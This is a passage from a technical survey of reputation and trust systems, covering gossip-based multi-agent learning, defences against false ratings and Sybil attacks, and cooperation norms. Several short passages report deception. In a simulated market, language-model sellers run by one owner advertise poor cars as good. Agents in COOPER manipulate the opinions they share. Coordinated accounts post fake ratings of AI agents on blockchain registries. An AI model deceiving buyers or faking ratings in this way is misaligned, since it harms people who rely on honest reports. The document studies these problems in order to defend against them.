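DeGroot's agents keep the same neighbours and learn nothing new about the target. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) combines DeGroot's averaging with new observations and a network that changes at every step. Its agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. At each step, the algorithm does four things.

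1. An agent that sees a target do something good or bad records a signal of +1 or −1. Its raw opinion becomes α × its previous opinion + (1 − α) × the signal. Without a signal, the opinion stays the same.
2. Each agent replaces its raw opinion with the average raw opinion of all agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius. With a radius of 0 it hears only itself, and with an infinite radius it hears everyone except the target.
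3. The target's reputation is the raw opinion of it averaged over all other agents and over the latest few steps that produced a signal.
4. Each agent's learning reward is its payoff from the game plus its own reputation, which lies between −1 and +1.

Opinions start at 0, and an agent that has never seen the target counts as much in the average as one that has watched it for a hundred steps. Suppose three of nine agents have an opinion of −1 and six have never seen the target. If all nine share their opinions, they all move to −0.33. This gives the six some information about the target, but it makes the three that saw the behaviour more lenient.

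In Wu and Silva's Prisoner's Dilemma, 15 agents sit at random at three tables of five in each round. Each agent chooses one action to play against all four others at its table and receives the average of the four payoffs, each of which is 3, 2, 1 or 0. Before choosing, it sees its own reputation and its opinions of the others. An agent that cooperates gets a +1 signal from everyone at the table. An agent that defects gets −1 from those who cooperated and no signal from those who also defected.

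The agents learned to defect without reputation but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it. Radii of 5, 10 and infinity gave nearly the same result. Wu and Silva suggest that the radius matters little because random seating soon lets agents see most of the population for themselves.

Another possible explanation is that an agent's reward includes the population's average opinion of it at every radius, even when nobody passes on an opinion. With these payoffs, defecting brings 1 more per round than cooperating, whatever the others do. Suppose a share *q* of the other agents always cooperates and the rest always defect. An agent that always cooperates gets 2*q* from the game, and its reputation approaches +1, so its reward is 2*q* + 1. An agent that always defects gets 1 + 2*q* from the game. Without broadcasting, only the cooperators think badly of it, so its reputation approaches −*q*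 and its reward is 1 + *q*. The cooperator is therefore ahead by *q*. If everyone shares opinions, the defector's reputation falls toward −1 and the cooperator's lead is 1.

In the long run, the reputation term removes the dilemma, because cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting as soon as anyone else cooperates. When 95% of the others cooperate, the lead is 0.95 without broadcasting and 1 with full broadcasting, so it is not surprising that the radius made little difference. Wu and Silva did not report a run of this game with a radius of 0, but this calculation suggests that the agents would have cooperated there too. They could have learned to cooperate without ever treating partners differently based on reputation. A run with visible reputations that did not affect the reward would show whether the agents treated partners differently.

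### Harvest

Wu and Silva's second game, Harvest, is harder for a single agent to observe. Ten agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back faster when other apples remain nearby and not at all where agents have picked everything. Agents see only their surroundings, and they can fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Observers give an agent −1 for eating one of the last two apples in view and +1 for leaving such an apple alone. Everyone in view gets −1 if no apples are visible. Firing at an agent also brings −1, unless the target's reputation is negative.

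| | No reputation | Radius 0 | Radius 5 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | about 50 | above 110 | above 110 | above 110, the highest |
| How late in the game agents still find apples | earliest | later, but varies a lot between runs | later | latest |
| Equality between agents | higher than with full sharing | about the same as without reputation | about the same as with radius 0 | lowest |

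Beams hit agents with a negative reputation most consistently when all agents shared opinions. Wu and Silva suggest that this also lowered equality, because everyone could recognize an agent with a bad reputation and others repeatedly removed it from play, which left it little chance to improve its standing. Sharing opinions within a radius of 5 kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality.

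The reward formula is the same at all three radii, so the differences between them show what spreading opinions adds. The comparison with the agents without reputation is harder to interpret. Wu and Silva call a radius of 0 a "fully private setting", but every agent's reward still depends on the average opinion of the whole population, as does the rule about whom an agent may fire at without blame, so something has to collect all the opinions and compute that average. The reputation term is also large compared with the reward from apples. An agent collects about 110 apples in a game of 1,000 steps, while an average reputation of 0.5 would add 500 to its reward. The experiment shows that agents will protect a shared resource if they are rewarded for it based on a central record, and that passing on opinions makes the result more consistent. It doesn't show that private opinions and gossip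 would be enough without that record.

### Learning how to rate

Wu and Silva wrote the rules for good and bad behaviour by hand, and they cite two models that learn some of these rules. The first is LR2, which Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It places 400 agents on a grid, where each plays a social dilemma with its four neighbours. Every agent learns two things, whether to cooperate and how to rate its neighbours from 0 to 1. It learns to give the ratings that lead its neighbours to behave in ways that benefit it, with a penalty for disagreeing with the neighbours' other raters. An agent's reputation is a running average of its neighbours' ratings, and it scales the payoff:

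reward = payoff × (β + (1 − β) × reputation)

If β is 0.5, a reputation of 0 halves an agent's payoff and a reputation of 1 leaves it unchanged. Suppose cooperators have a reputation of 0.9 and defectors 0.1. If a defector gets a payoff of 1.3 against a cooperator, and two cooperators get 1 each, the defector's reward is 1.3 × 0.55, or about 0.72, while each of the two cooperators gets 0.95.

Ren and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from *Gossip Agents*, training agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated, and its columns give the payoffs when only one of the two agents cooperates. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each.

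| | Defector 1.1, cooperator −0.1 | Defector 1.3, cooperator −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation visible but not in the reward | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Visible reputations were enough for cooperation when defecting brought only a small gain. With the larger gain, cooperation depended entirely on the reward. Cooperation was highest when the penalty for disagreement had a small weight of 0.2. In the hardest dilemma tested, giving agreement as much weight as the agent's own interest produced the worst result. Some shared judgement helps neighbours send the same message, but agents that give agreement too much weight may stop reporting what happened to them.

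### Learning how to listen

In LR2, an agent's opinions affect only the agents around it. COOPER, the model in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), lets opinions spread further and leaves reputation out of the reward. Each agent has three learned parts. The first merges the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours, the second decides whether to cooperate, and the third revises the agent's opinion of a partner based on their last two meetings. Agents exchange opinions with their neighbours on a fixed network but are paired at random to play the game.

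Song and colleagues also criticize LR2's reward because a high reputation increases the loss of a cooperator whose partner defects. With a payoff of −0.3, the reward would be −0.15 for an agent with no reputation and −0.3 for one with a perfect reputation. This larger loss is most harmful early in training, when exploitation is common.

COOPER's main test is a donation game in which an agent gives up 0.3 to give its partner 0.5. Ten agents on a network with a few well-connected hubs learned to cooperate 72.6% of the time. When Song and colleagues removed the part that uses neighbours' opinions, cooperation fell considerably. When they removed the part that learns from the agent's own meetings, cooperation never developed. In this test, neighbours' opinions were useful only if agents kept adding first-hand evidence.

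Cooperation was also lower in larger populations, at 39.8% with 30 agents and 33.6% with 60. Song and colleagues suspect that opinions take longer to spread in larger networks, where agents are about 2.5 to 3 links apart on average instead of 1.6. But they trained all three populations for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may just have needed more training. Cooperation was also only 38% when all agents started with the best possible opinion of each other instead of a neutral one.

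When all ten agents were connected, they learned to lower their opinion of a partner after cooperating with it and to raise that opinion after defecting. The learned reputation therefore mostly recorded when it was an agent's turn to cooperate. Two agents alternated between cooperating and defecting, and each earned 0.2 and then 0, an average of 0.1 per meeting. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. But in their two-player illustration, an agent's next move depends only on its previous one, so a partner that always defected would get 0.5 in every second meeting, an average of 0.25 instead of 0.1.

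COOPER did better when the others already had a sensible rule. Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among nine that defect unless a partner's reputation is above 0.5. These nine raise or lower a partner's reputation by 0.25 after each meeting. Reputations start at 0, so on their own the nine would defect forever. The COOPER agent learned to keep cooperating until its reputation passed the threshold, which takes three good meetings if no opinions spread. When it was a hub, its neighbours quickly passed on their good opinion of it. It also rated them higher once they cooperated, and they then began to cooperate with each other.

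In all these runs, agents passed on their opinions truthfully. When Song and colleagues let the ten agents in the donation game manipulate what they shared, cooperation fell from 72.6% to 47%.

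## False and biased reports

F2 reports that 6 of its 20 dealings with B went well. Even if this is true, it may mislead A, because F2 may have stricter standards than A or B may treat F2 worse than it treats A. F2 may also be lying. If B is a rival, F2 could have had 14 good dealings and 6 bad ones and swapped the numbers. Giving a falsely low rating is called bad-mouthing, and giving a falsely high one, perhaps to help an ally, is called ballot stuffing.

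Agents can also collude. *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) mentions a case in which three men rated each other positively several times and later sold a fake painting for a very high price. In a Sybil attack, a single owner opens many accounts to pose as many witnesses.

A can't tell from F2's numbers which of these has happened, and each calls for a different response. If F2 swapped its numbers, A should swap them back. If F2 is strict, A should raise the numbers. If B treats F2 worse than it treats A, then A should mostly ignore them.

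Teacy and colleagues divide defences against false reports into endogenous methods, which compare the reports with one another, and exogenous methods, which use other information, such as how accurate a witness has been in the past.

### Dropping reports that differ from the majority

In 2004 Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added an endogenous filter to the Beta Reputation System. It works as follows:

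1. The service adds up all witnesses' counts for the target and calculates the beta mean.
2. It then draws a beta curve for each witness, based on that witness's counts alone, and marks the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the area under it.
3. If the combined mean falls in either of these tails, the service drops the witness's report.
4. It recalculates the mean from the remaining reports and repeats the test until it drops no more.

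For B, the combined mean of A, F1 and F2 is 0.472. About 8% of the area under F1's curve and about 93% of the area under F2's lie below this value. Neither percentage is in the outer 1%, so the filter keeps both reports and the estimate stays at 0.472.

The filter makes it even easier for F2 to gain influence by claiming 60 good dealings out of 200. That claim alone lowers the combined mean to 0.33. Only 0.8% of the area under F1's curve lies below this value, so the service would also drop F1, and the estimate would fall to 0.311. The filter follows the majority of reported dealings, even though two of the three agents had mostly good dealings with B.

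If most witnesses lie, the filter removes the honest ones. Suppose a target always behaves well and has 20 witnesses, each with three dealings. Six honest witnesses each report three good dealings, and fourteen liars each report three bad ones. The combined mean is 19 ÷ 62, or 0.31, which is in the lowest 1% of each honest witness's curve. The service therefore drops the six honest reports and keeps the false ones, which lowers its estimate for the target to 0.02.

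When exactly half of the witnesses lie, the combined mean is one half. Once each witness has reported six dealings, that value is in the tail of every witness's curve, so the filter drops them all. In *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen saw this happen in a simulated market. Over 120 days, the filter caught nearly all the liars but also came to label nearly every honest buyer a liar.

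They also found that the filter can drop honest reports that agree with the majority. If a seller has 500 good ratings and no bad ones, its mean reputation is 0.998. A buyer that has given it one, two or three good ratings has less than 1% of the area under its curve above that value, so the filter drops the buyer's ratings as dishonest.

Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* that an assessor shows confirmation bias when it drops evidence because it doesn't fit the rest. In their simple model, a target's integrity lies in one of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1, and each report has a 50% chance of naming the right interval. One assessor receives reports of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.72, in that order. After the first two, it is confident that the target is bad, so it drops the third. Another assessor has already had a good dealing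 with the target, of quality 0.76, and a report of 0.43. When it receives the same three reports, it drops 0.04 and 0.07 and keeps 0.72.

Early errors can therefore become permanent. The first two reports give the same wrong interval with a probability of 1/36. When this happens, the assessor tends to reject correct reports and accept misleading ones, and its error grows with each new report. In a simulation with ten reports, the filter rejected correct reports in 15% to 20% of cases. Assessors that used it earned less than those that didn't, but much more than those that ignored all reports.

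Muller and colleagues instead keep every report and allow for the chance that it is wrong when calculating probabilities, so conflicting reports make the result less certain. Whitby's filter processes all reports together, so their order doesn't matter, but it discards the evidence against its conclusion. Sreenivas and Rao's weights are open to a similar objection, because they reduce a friend's influence for disagreeing with the assessor. However, Muller and colleagues' proof assumes that witnesses do not collude, so it doesn't cover collusive attacks, which are the hardest to defend against.

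### Checking what followed a witness's earlier reports

TRAVOS uses the exogenous approach. When an assessor isn't confident enough in its own record and asks witnesses, it first checks how well each witness's earlier reports predicted the assessor's own later experience. This check applies whatever the reason for a misleading report, because the assessor only needs to know whether the witness's reports are a good guide for it.

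A divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bins. The beta mean of F2's report on B is 7 ÷ 22, or 0.318, which is in the bin from 0.2 to 0.4. A looks up all the earlier occasions when F2 gave a report with a mean in this bin and A then dealt with the agent it described. Suppose there were eight such dealings and two went well. A draws the beta curve for two good and six bad dealings, and F2's accuracy is the area under the curve inside the bin, here 0.51. With thirty good dealings out of a hundred, the accuracy would be about 0.97. With no such dealings, the curve would be flat and the accuracy would be 0.2, the width of the bin.

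A then moves the report toward total ignorance, which is the flat curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + accuracy × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted deviation = 0.289 + accuracy × (reported deviation − 0.289)

With an accuracy of 0.5, the mean of F2's report moves from 0.318 to 0.409, and its standard deviation from 0.097 to 0.193. Finally, A converts the result back into counts. If *m* is the adjusted mean and *s* the adjusted deviation, these are

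good = *m*²(1 − *m*) ÷ *s*² − *m* − 1

bad = *m*(1 − *m*)² ÷ *s*² − (1 − *m*) − 1

F2's twenty dealings now count as about 3.5, with 1.25 good and 2.25 bad. If A accepts F1's report in full, A has 11.25 good dealings and 6.25 bad ones, and its estimate of B rises from 0.472 to 0.628. If F1's accuracy is also 0.5, F1's ten dealings count as 2.5 and the estimate is 0.573.

Teacy and colleagues adjust the standard deviation rather than the counts because this reduces large counts far more than small ones. If A simply halved the counts, a claim of 200 dealings would still count as 100. In TRAVOS, a report of 60 good dealings out of 200 counts as only 6.3 dealings when the accuracy is 0.5, and no report with the same proportion can count as more than about 8.5. This limit rises to about 258 at an accuracy of 0.9.

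A judges each report by the accuracy of F2's similar past reports, so F2 needs a record of accurate warnings to make a false one credible. Accurate praise of good agents isn't enough. But A will probably avoid the agents that F2 warns it about, so it will rarely find out whether the warnings were right. A's estimate of the accuracy of F2's unfavourable reports may therefore stay near 0.2 even if they are all true.

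The method also can't detect a problem that affects only reports on B. If other agents treat A and F2 alike but B treats F2 worse, F2 will have an excellent record, and A will give F2's report on B nearly full weight.

### TRAVOS against the majority filter

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System, including Whitby's filter. A consumer with no experience of the 101 providers had to estimate their behaviour from the reports of 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported their true counts, noisy ones added random errors, and liars reported 1 minus the true mean to mislead as much as possible. The witnesses were all accurate, all noisy, all liars, or half accurate and half either noisy or liars. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

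A consumer that guesses 0.5 for every provider is wrong by 0.25 on average, and one that believes a well-informed liar completely is wrong by about 0.50. TRAVOS and the filter both beat the 0.5 guess when none or half of the witnesses lied, but did worse than it when all of them lied. In every population with liars, TRAVOS's error was no larger than the filter's, and it was smaller when all the witnesses lied. TRAVOS's error also shrank as the consumer gained experience with the witnesses, while the filter's stayed the same because the filter doesn't learn.

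The filter had a small, statistically significant advantage only when all the witnesses were noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past interactions with each. The random errors averaged out to zero, so removing the extreme reports helped. TRAVOS also needed time to learn. When half of the witnesses lied and the consumer had ten past interactions with each, combining reports with its own experience was temporarily less accurate than relying on that experience alone. The problem disappeared with 20 interactions.

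Results were similar overall in Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen's market of 90 buyers and six sellers, but when 30% of buyers lied, TRAVOS did worse than the filter during the first ten days. Buyers still had too little experience to check anyone's reports, whereas the filter could use everyone's ratings from the start. When sellers behaved well at first and then began to cheat, TRAVOS's ability to tell liars from honest buyers fell almost to the level of chance. A buyer that had truthfully praised such a seller looked like a liar once the seller cheated someone who had believed the praise.

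### Reinterpreting a biased witness

If F2's reports are usually wrong, TRAVOS ignores them. But a witness that is always wrong in the same way is still informative. If A knew that F2 always swaps its counts of good and bad dealings, it could read a report of 6 good dealings out of 20 as 14 out of 20.

*Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents BLADE, a model in which the assessor initially knows neither the target's qualities nor how each witness turns those qualities into a rating. The assessor learns about both from experience and uses what it learns to interpret the witnesses' ratings. BLADE therefore needs no separate rule for detecting and discounting unreliable witnesses. It also allows targets and witnesses to change over time.

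Suppose A has learned from other agents that F2 approves of 40% of the dealings that A would call good, and none of those that A would call bad. If B's dealings are good by A's standards with probability *p*, F2 should approve of a fraction 0.4*p* of them. F2 approved of 30%, so *p* is about 0.75. Interpreted this way, F2's report supports A's experience with B, which it had seemed to contradict.

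HABIT, a later model by Teacy and others, uses probabilities on two levels. The lower level describes how a target behaves toward each agent separately, and the upper level describes how these behaviours vary together from one target to the next. Suppose the agents that treated F2 well 30% of the time have usually treated A well about 70% of the time. If F2 reports 30% for B, A can expect roughly 70% from B, whether the gap arises because F2 lies, is strict or is treated worse than A. If F2's experiences are unrelated to A's, F2's report has no effect on A's estimate.

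HABIT builds on Teacy's work on the TRAVOS-C model in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (2006). TRAVOS-C handles behaviour on a continuous scale, such as delivery times, and learns how strongly the behaviour of similar agents is correlated. An assessor can therefore estimate an unknown target's behaviour from that of other agents that share its characteristics, even with few or no reports about the target.

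These models require more of the assessor than TRAVOS does. To learn how F2's reports relate to its own experience, A must have dealt with many of the agents that F2 has reported on, and F2's bias must be fairly stable. A witness that reports honestly on everyone except B would mislead an assessor that uses BLADE or HABIT too.

### One owner with many witnesses

An owner can avoid a bad record by creating new witnesses, and TRAVOS limits the influence of each witness but not their number. A new witness has an accuracy of 0.2, so each of its reports has only a small effect. Suppose several unknown witnesses each report twenty bad dealings with B and no good ones. A counts each report as about 0.3 good dealings and 0.9 bad ones. If A's estimate from its own four dealings with B is 0.667, four of these reports lower it to 0.485, and ten lower it to 0.39.

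Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in a simulated market with 20 buyers and 20 sellers over 100 days. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, competed for half of all purchases. The lying buyers supported the dishonest one, and the honest buyers used a trust model to choose between the two. The table shows scores averaged over 50 runs, where 1 means the honest buyers always chose the honest seller and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. In the last column, buyers first ignore every witness whose trustworthiness is below 0.5 according to TRAVOS, then apply the majority filter to the rest.

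| Behaviour of the liars | Liars among the 20 buyers | Majority filter | TRAVOS | TRAVOS, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 6 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Rate fairly at first, then lie | 6 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Open a new account after each lie | 6 | −0.48 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Always lie | 14 | −0.98 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Rate fairly at first, then lie | 14 | −0.63 | −0.60 | −0.57 |
| Open a new account after each lie | 14 | −0.60 | −1.00 | 0.98 |

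New accounts defeated the filter even when only six buyers lied, because the filter drops a report more readily when it rests on more evidence. An account with a single bad rating has such a wide curve that the filter keeps its report unless the combined mean is above 0.90. An honest buyer with 50 good dealings has a narrow curve, and the filter drops that buyer's report as soon as the mean falls below about 0.91.

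With fourteen liars and new accounts, honest buyers using TRAVOS always chose the dishonest seller. TRAVOS discounted the new accounts only slightly, and there were too many of them. The combined method worked because it cut off every account whose trustworthiness was even a little below 0.5. It failed against liars that began with fair ratings, because their trustworthiness was slightly above 0.5. Another combination, which replaced TRAVOS with an earlier model by Zhang and Cohen, scored at least 0.87 against all six attacks. The attacks were simple, though, and the liars did not adapt to the defence.

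*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) describes the ACT model, whose agents learn by trial and error which witnesses to ask, how much weight to give each one, and how much weight to give their own experience relative to all the reports. In FIRE, the designers set this last balance by hand. Yu found ACT robust against colluding witnesses.

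### Fake feedback in registries of AI agents

Since January 2026, AI agents have had a public rating system in which it is very easy to create fake raters. The system follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorized operators. An owner can get around this restriction by opening another account.

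In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They looked for fake reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagging groups of reviewers with a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
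| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Accounts funded from the same source don't necessarily have the same owner, because a platform may fund its users' accounts. But other evidence also suggests that many ratings are not based on real dealings. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment agents there use for services. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. The largest groups of linked reviewers rated many agents one after another, using the same scores and labels.

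Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised an agent's average score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, the median change was close to zero.

The registry summarizes ratings with a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more top rating would lift the median agent above 90. Honest reviewers also use different scales. Ratings labeled "review" on Ethereum mix marks out of 5 with marks out of 100, so an average treats 4 out of 5 as 4 out of 100.

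Majority filtering would not help on Base if the flagged reviewers are coordinated, because they outnumber the others nine to one. Checking past reports would also be difficult, because few reviewers seem to have dealt with the agents they rated. The market is still young, and at most 15% of the registered agents on any of the three blockchains had a valid registration file that listed a service. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores. The reviewers are identified only by account addresses, so some may be people.

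*Agent Bazaar* (2026) estimated what a fraudulent owner can earn when ratings are honest, using a simulated used-car market. All buyers and all twelve sellers were language models, and buyers rated sellers after each purchase. One owner controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When the owner had three sellers, they earned less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, they earned 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. The fraudulent sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers kept nearly perfect ones, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. The fraud also hurt honest sellers, because buyers became wary and made about six bids per round instead of ten.

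Recent proposals try to limit what an owner gains from having more accounts. They treat trust as flowing through a network whose links each have a limited capacity. If A gives F2's recommendations a total weight of five dealings, and all of an owner's fake accounts are connected to A only through F2, their combined influence on A is at most five dealings, however many accounts there are. *AgentValve* (2026) uses this kind of limit when deciding which payments between agents to authorize.

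*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces written ratings with records of payments, using 66 million transactions by AI agents worth $6.1 million in total. A provider's rating for a particular buyer depends on the paths of payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending, which made it about 23 times as hard as with a standard method that compares buyers by similarity. However, the average transaction was worth only about nine cents, so an attacker could still manipulate a low-spending buyer's ratings for a small sum. A buyer that has never paid anyone has no trusted providers to start from, so it would need another source of information for its first choices.

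## When passed-on opinions sustain cooperation

In the tests of FIRE and TRAVOS, providers behaved the same whatever consumers thought of them. Evolutionary game theorists study when the prospect of a bad reputation is enough to make strangers cooperate, mostly using a game simpler than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The donation game

In the donation game, a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. If the donor refuses, neither agent gains or loses anything. The examples here use *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. If two agents decide at the same time whether to help each other, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both get 2 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, it loses 1 and the other gains 3.

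Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a version in which no pair meets twice and every agent alternates between giving and receiving. They prove that self-interested agents always refuse to help if only the recipient sees what the donor did. Whoever A meets next can't know whether A helped B, so A loses 1 by helping and gains nothing in return.

Now suppose that every agent hears what each donor did, and that agents stop helping anyone who has refused an agent in good standing. The result depends on how much A cares about later payoffs. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If A always helps, it pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* again, and so on. This is worth

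−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − γ²)

If A refuses, it saves *c*, but nobody helps it again. It then has no reason to help others, so all its later payoffs are 0. Helping is at least as good as refusing if

γ ≥ *c* ÷ *b*

With these numbers, A must value a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as the same payoff today. The same condition applies to two agents that keep meeting and play Tit-for-Tat in the simultaneous version. If news always travels, strangers can therefore cooperate as easily as regular partners.

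News does not always travel. As an illustration, suppose that others hear of a refusal only with probability *p*. A single refusal still saves A *c*, but with probability *p* it costs A everything it would have earned from the next round on. Helping pays if

*c* ≤ *p*γ(*b* − γ*c*) ÷ (1 − γ²)

When γ is 0.5, *p* must be at least 0.6. When γ is 0.9, about 0.1 is enough, and when γ is 0.99, about 0.01. Patient agents need very little gossip because they have more future help to lose. But the formula assumes that all news is accurate. If others heard one in twenty acts of help as a refusal, an agent that always helped would have less than a 50% chance of still being in good standing after 14 donations.

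The recipients must also be willing to report. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a recipient's own payoffs don't depend on what it reports, so it has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. If reporting lowered its payoff even slightly, it would do better to stay silent. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* suggests one reason to report, since agents cooperate with gossipers because gossipers spread those agents' reputations.

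Cooperation also fails if the agents know which round is the last. The last donor refuses because no later donor can punish it. The donor before it also refuses, because the last donor will refuse whatever happens, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Even without a known last round, universal refusal remains an equilibrium, because an agent that helps only loses *c* if nobody responds to reports. The condition on γ therefore shows that cooperation can last, not that it will arise. Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to see which outcome language models reach.

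Their proof for gossip has a gap. Recipients report every refusal as a defection, even a refusal to help a known defector, so a donor that punishes a defector damages its own reputation and would do better to help. The calculation above avoids this problem because it counts only refusals to help agents in good standing. Cooperation thus depends on how observers judge a refusal.

### Four rules for judging donors

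Researchers call a rule for judging donors a social norm. Four well-known norms all approve of helping a good agent and disapprove of refusing one. They differ in how they treat donors that meet an agent with a bad reputation:

- Under image scoring, only the donor's action matters. Help is always good and refusal is always bad.
- Under simple standing, the donor may either help or refuse a bad agent without losing its good name.
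- Under shunning, a donor that meets a bad agent becomes bad whatever it does.
- Under stern judging, the donor must refuse a bad agent, and helping it is bad.

These norms can lead to very different opinions of B. Suppose that the 40 dealings in the running example were donations by B, and that "went well" means B helped. B helped F2, which has a bad reputation, six times and refused it fourteen times. B helped the other agents, which are in good standing, twelve times and refused them eight times.

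The table shows what share of B's acts each norm counts as good. Its last column comes from a simulation in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). In the simulation, 100 agents imitate one another's successful strategies, *b* is five times *c*, and everyone has the same opinion of each agent.

| Norm | Helping a bad agent | Refusing a bad agent | Share of B's acts that count as good | Average cooperation |
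|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.65 | 0.96 |

Most of the formulas in the earlier sections work like image scoring. FIRE and the beta models rate B by how it behaved, regardless of the standing of the agent it dealt with. If B refused F2 because F2 is a known cheat, the refusal still lowers B's rating.

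Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate what a good reputation is worth when everyone shares the same opinions. In their model, an agent is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient whenever it plays, and its reputation changes only when it is the donor. On average, it receives once before its reputation changes again. If donors help good agents and refuse bad ones, a good reputation is therefore worth exactly *b* under all four norms. If observers make the wrong judgement with probability μ, helping a good agent raises the donor's chance of a good reputation from μ to 1 − μ. This is worth the cost if

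(1 − 2μ)*b* > *c*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helping benefits the donor as long as fewer than a third of judgements are wrong. Under image scoring, the same condition applies to bad recipients, so whenever helping good agents is worthwhile, helping bad ones is too, and agents have no reason to refuse defectors. Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by refusing a bad one, without giving anything up. Refusing bad agents is also better for the donor under shunning, but bad reputations spread from recipients to donors, and even rare errors eventually leave half of all agents with a bad reputation.

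Simple standing and stern judging belong to the "leading eight", the eight norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified in the 2000s. The other six also consider the donor's previous reputation. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, all eight let a good donor refuse a bad agent without losing its good standing, and let a bad donor regain good standing by helping a good agent. Agents can therefore recover from a mistake, whereas in the calculation with γ a single refusal ends all help.

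### How one error spreads

These results assume that everyone agrees about who is good. Suppose that A, B and F1 think well of each other, and that B helps F1. A mistakes this for a refusal and now considers B bad. When A next has the chance to help B, A refuses, as simple standing and stern judging both allow. But F1 knows that B helped, so F1 thinks A has refused a good agent and now considers A bad. F1 will then refuse A, and any agent that still thinks well of A will consider F1 bad for it. One misread donation can therefore lead to a series of refusals among agents that all follow the norm.

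Under stern judging, helping spreads the disagreement too. If F1 helps B, A thinks F1 has helped a bad agent and lowers its opinion of F1. Simple standing avoids this because it always counts helping as good. Under image scoring, observers don't need an opinion of B to judge A, so disagreement doesn't spread in this way, but A loses its good reputation with everyone who sees it refuse to help B.

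Under stern judging, agents can quickly stop agreeing about one another. An observer approves of a donor only if the two agree about the recipient. If a share *r* of all opinions is good and opinions are independent, two agents agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)², which becomes the share of good opinions in the next round. Even if nobody makes another mistake, a starting share of 98% falls to 96%, 92%, 86%, 76%, 64%, 54% and then 50%, at which point an agent's opinion of another is no better than chance.

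Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all the leading eight under such conditions. Each agent kept its own list of good and bad agents, saw 90% of the donations it wasn't involved in, and misread 5% of what it saw. The agents could follow one of the eight norms, always help or always refuse, and they tended to copy others with higher payoffs. In these tests, *b* was five times *c*. The table shows how common each strategy was in the long run in populations of 50 agents.

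| Norm | Follow the norm | Always help | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| Standing | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| Judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

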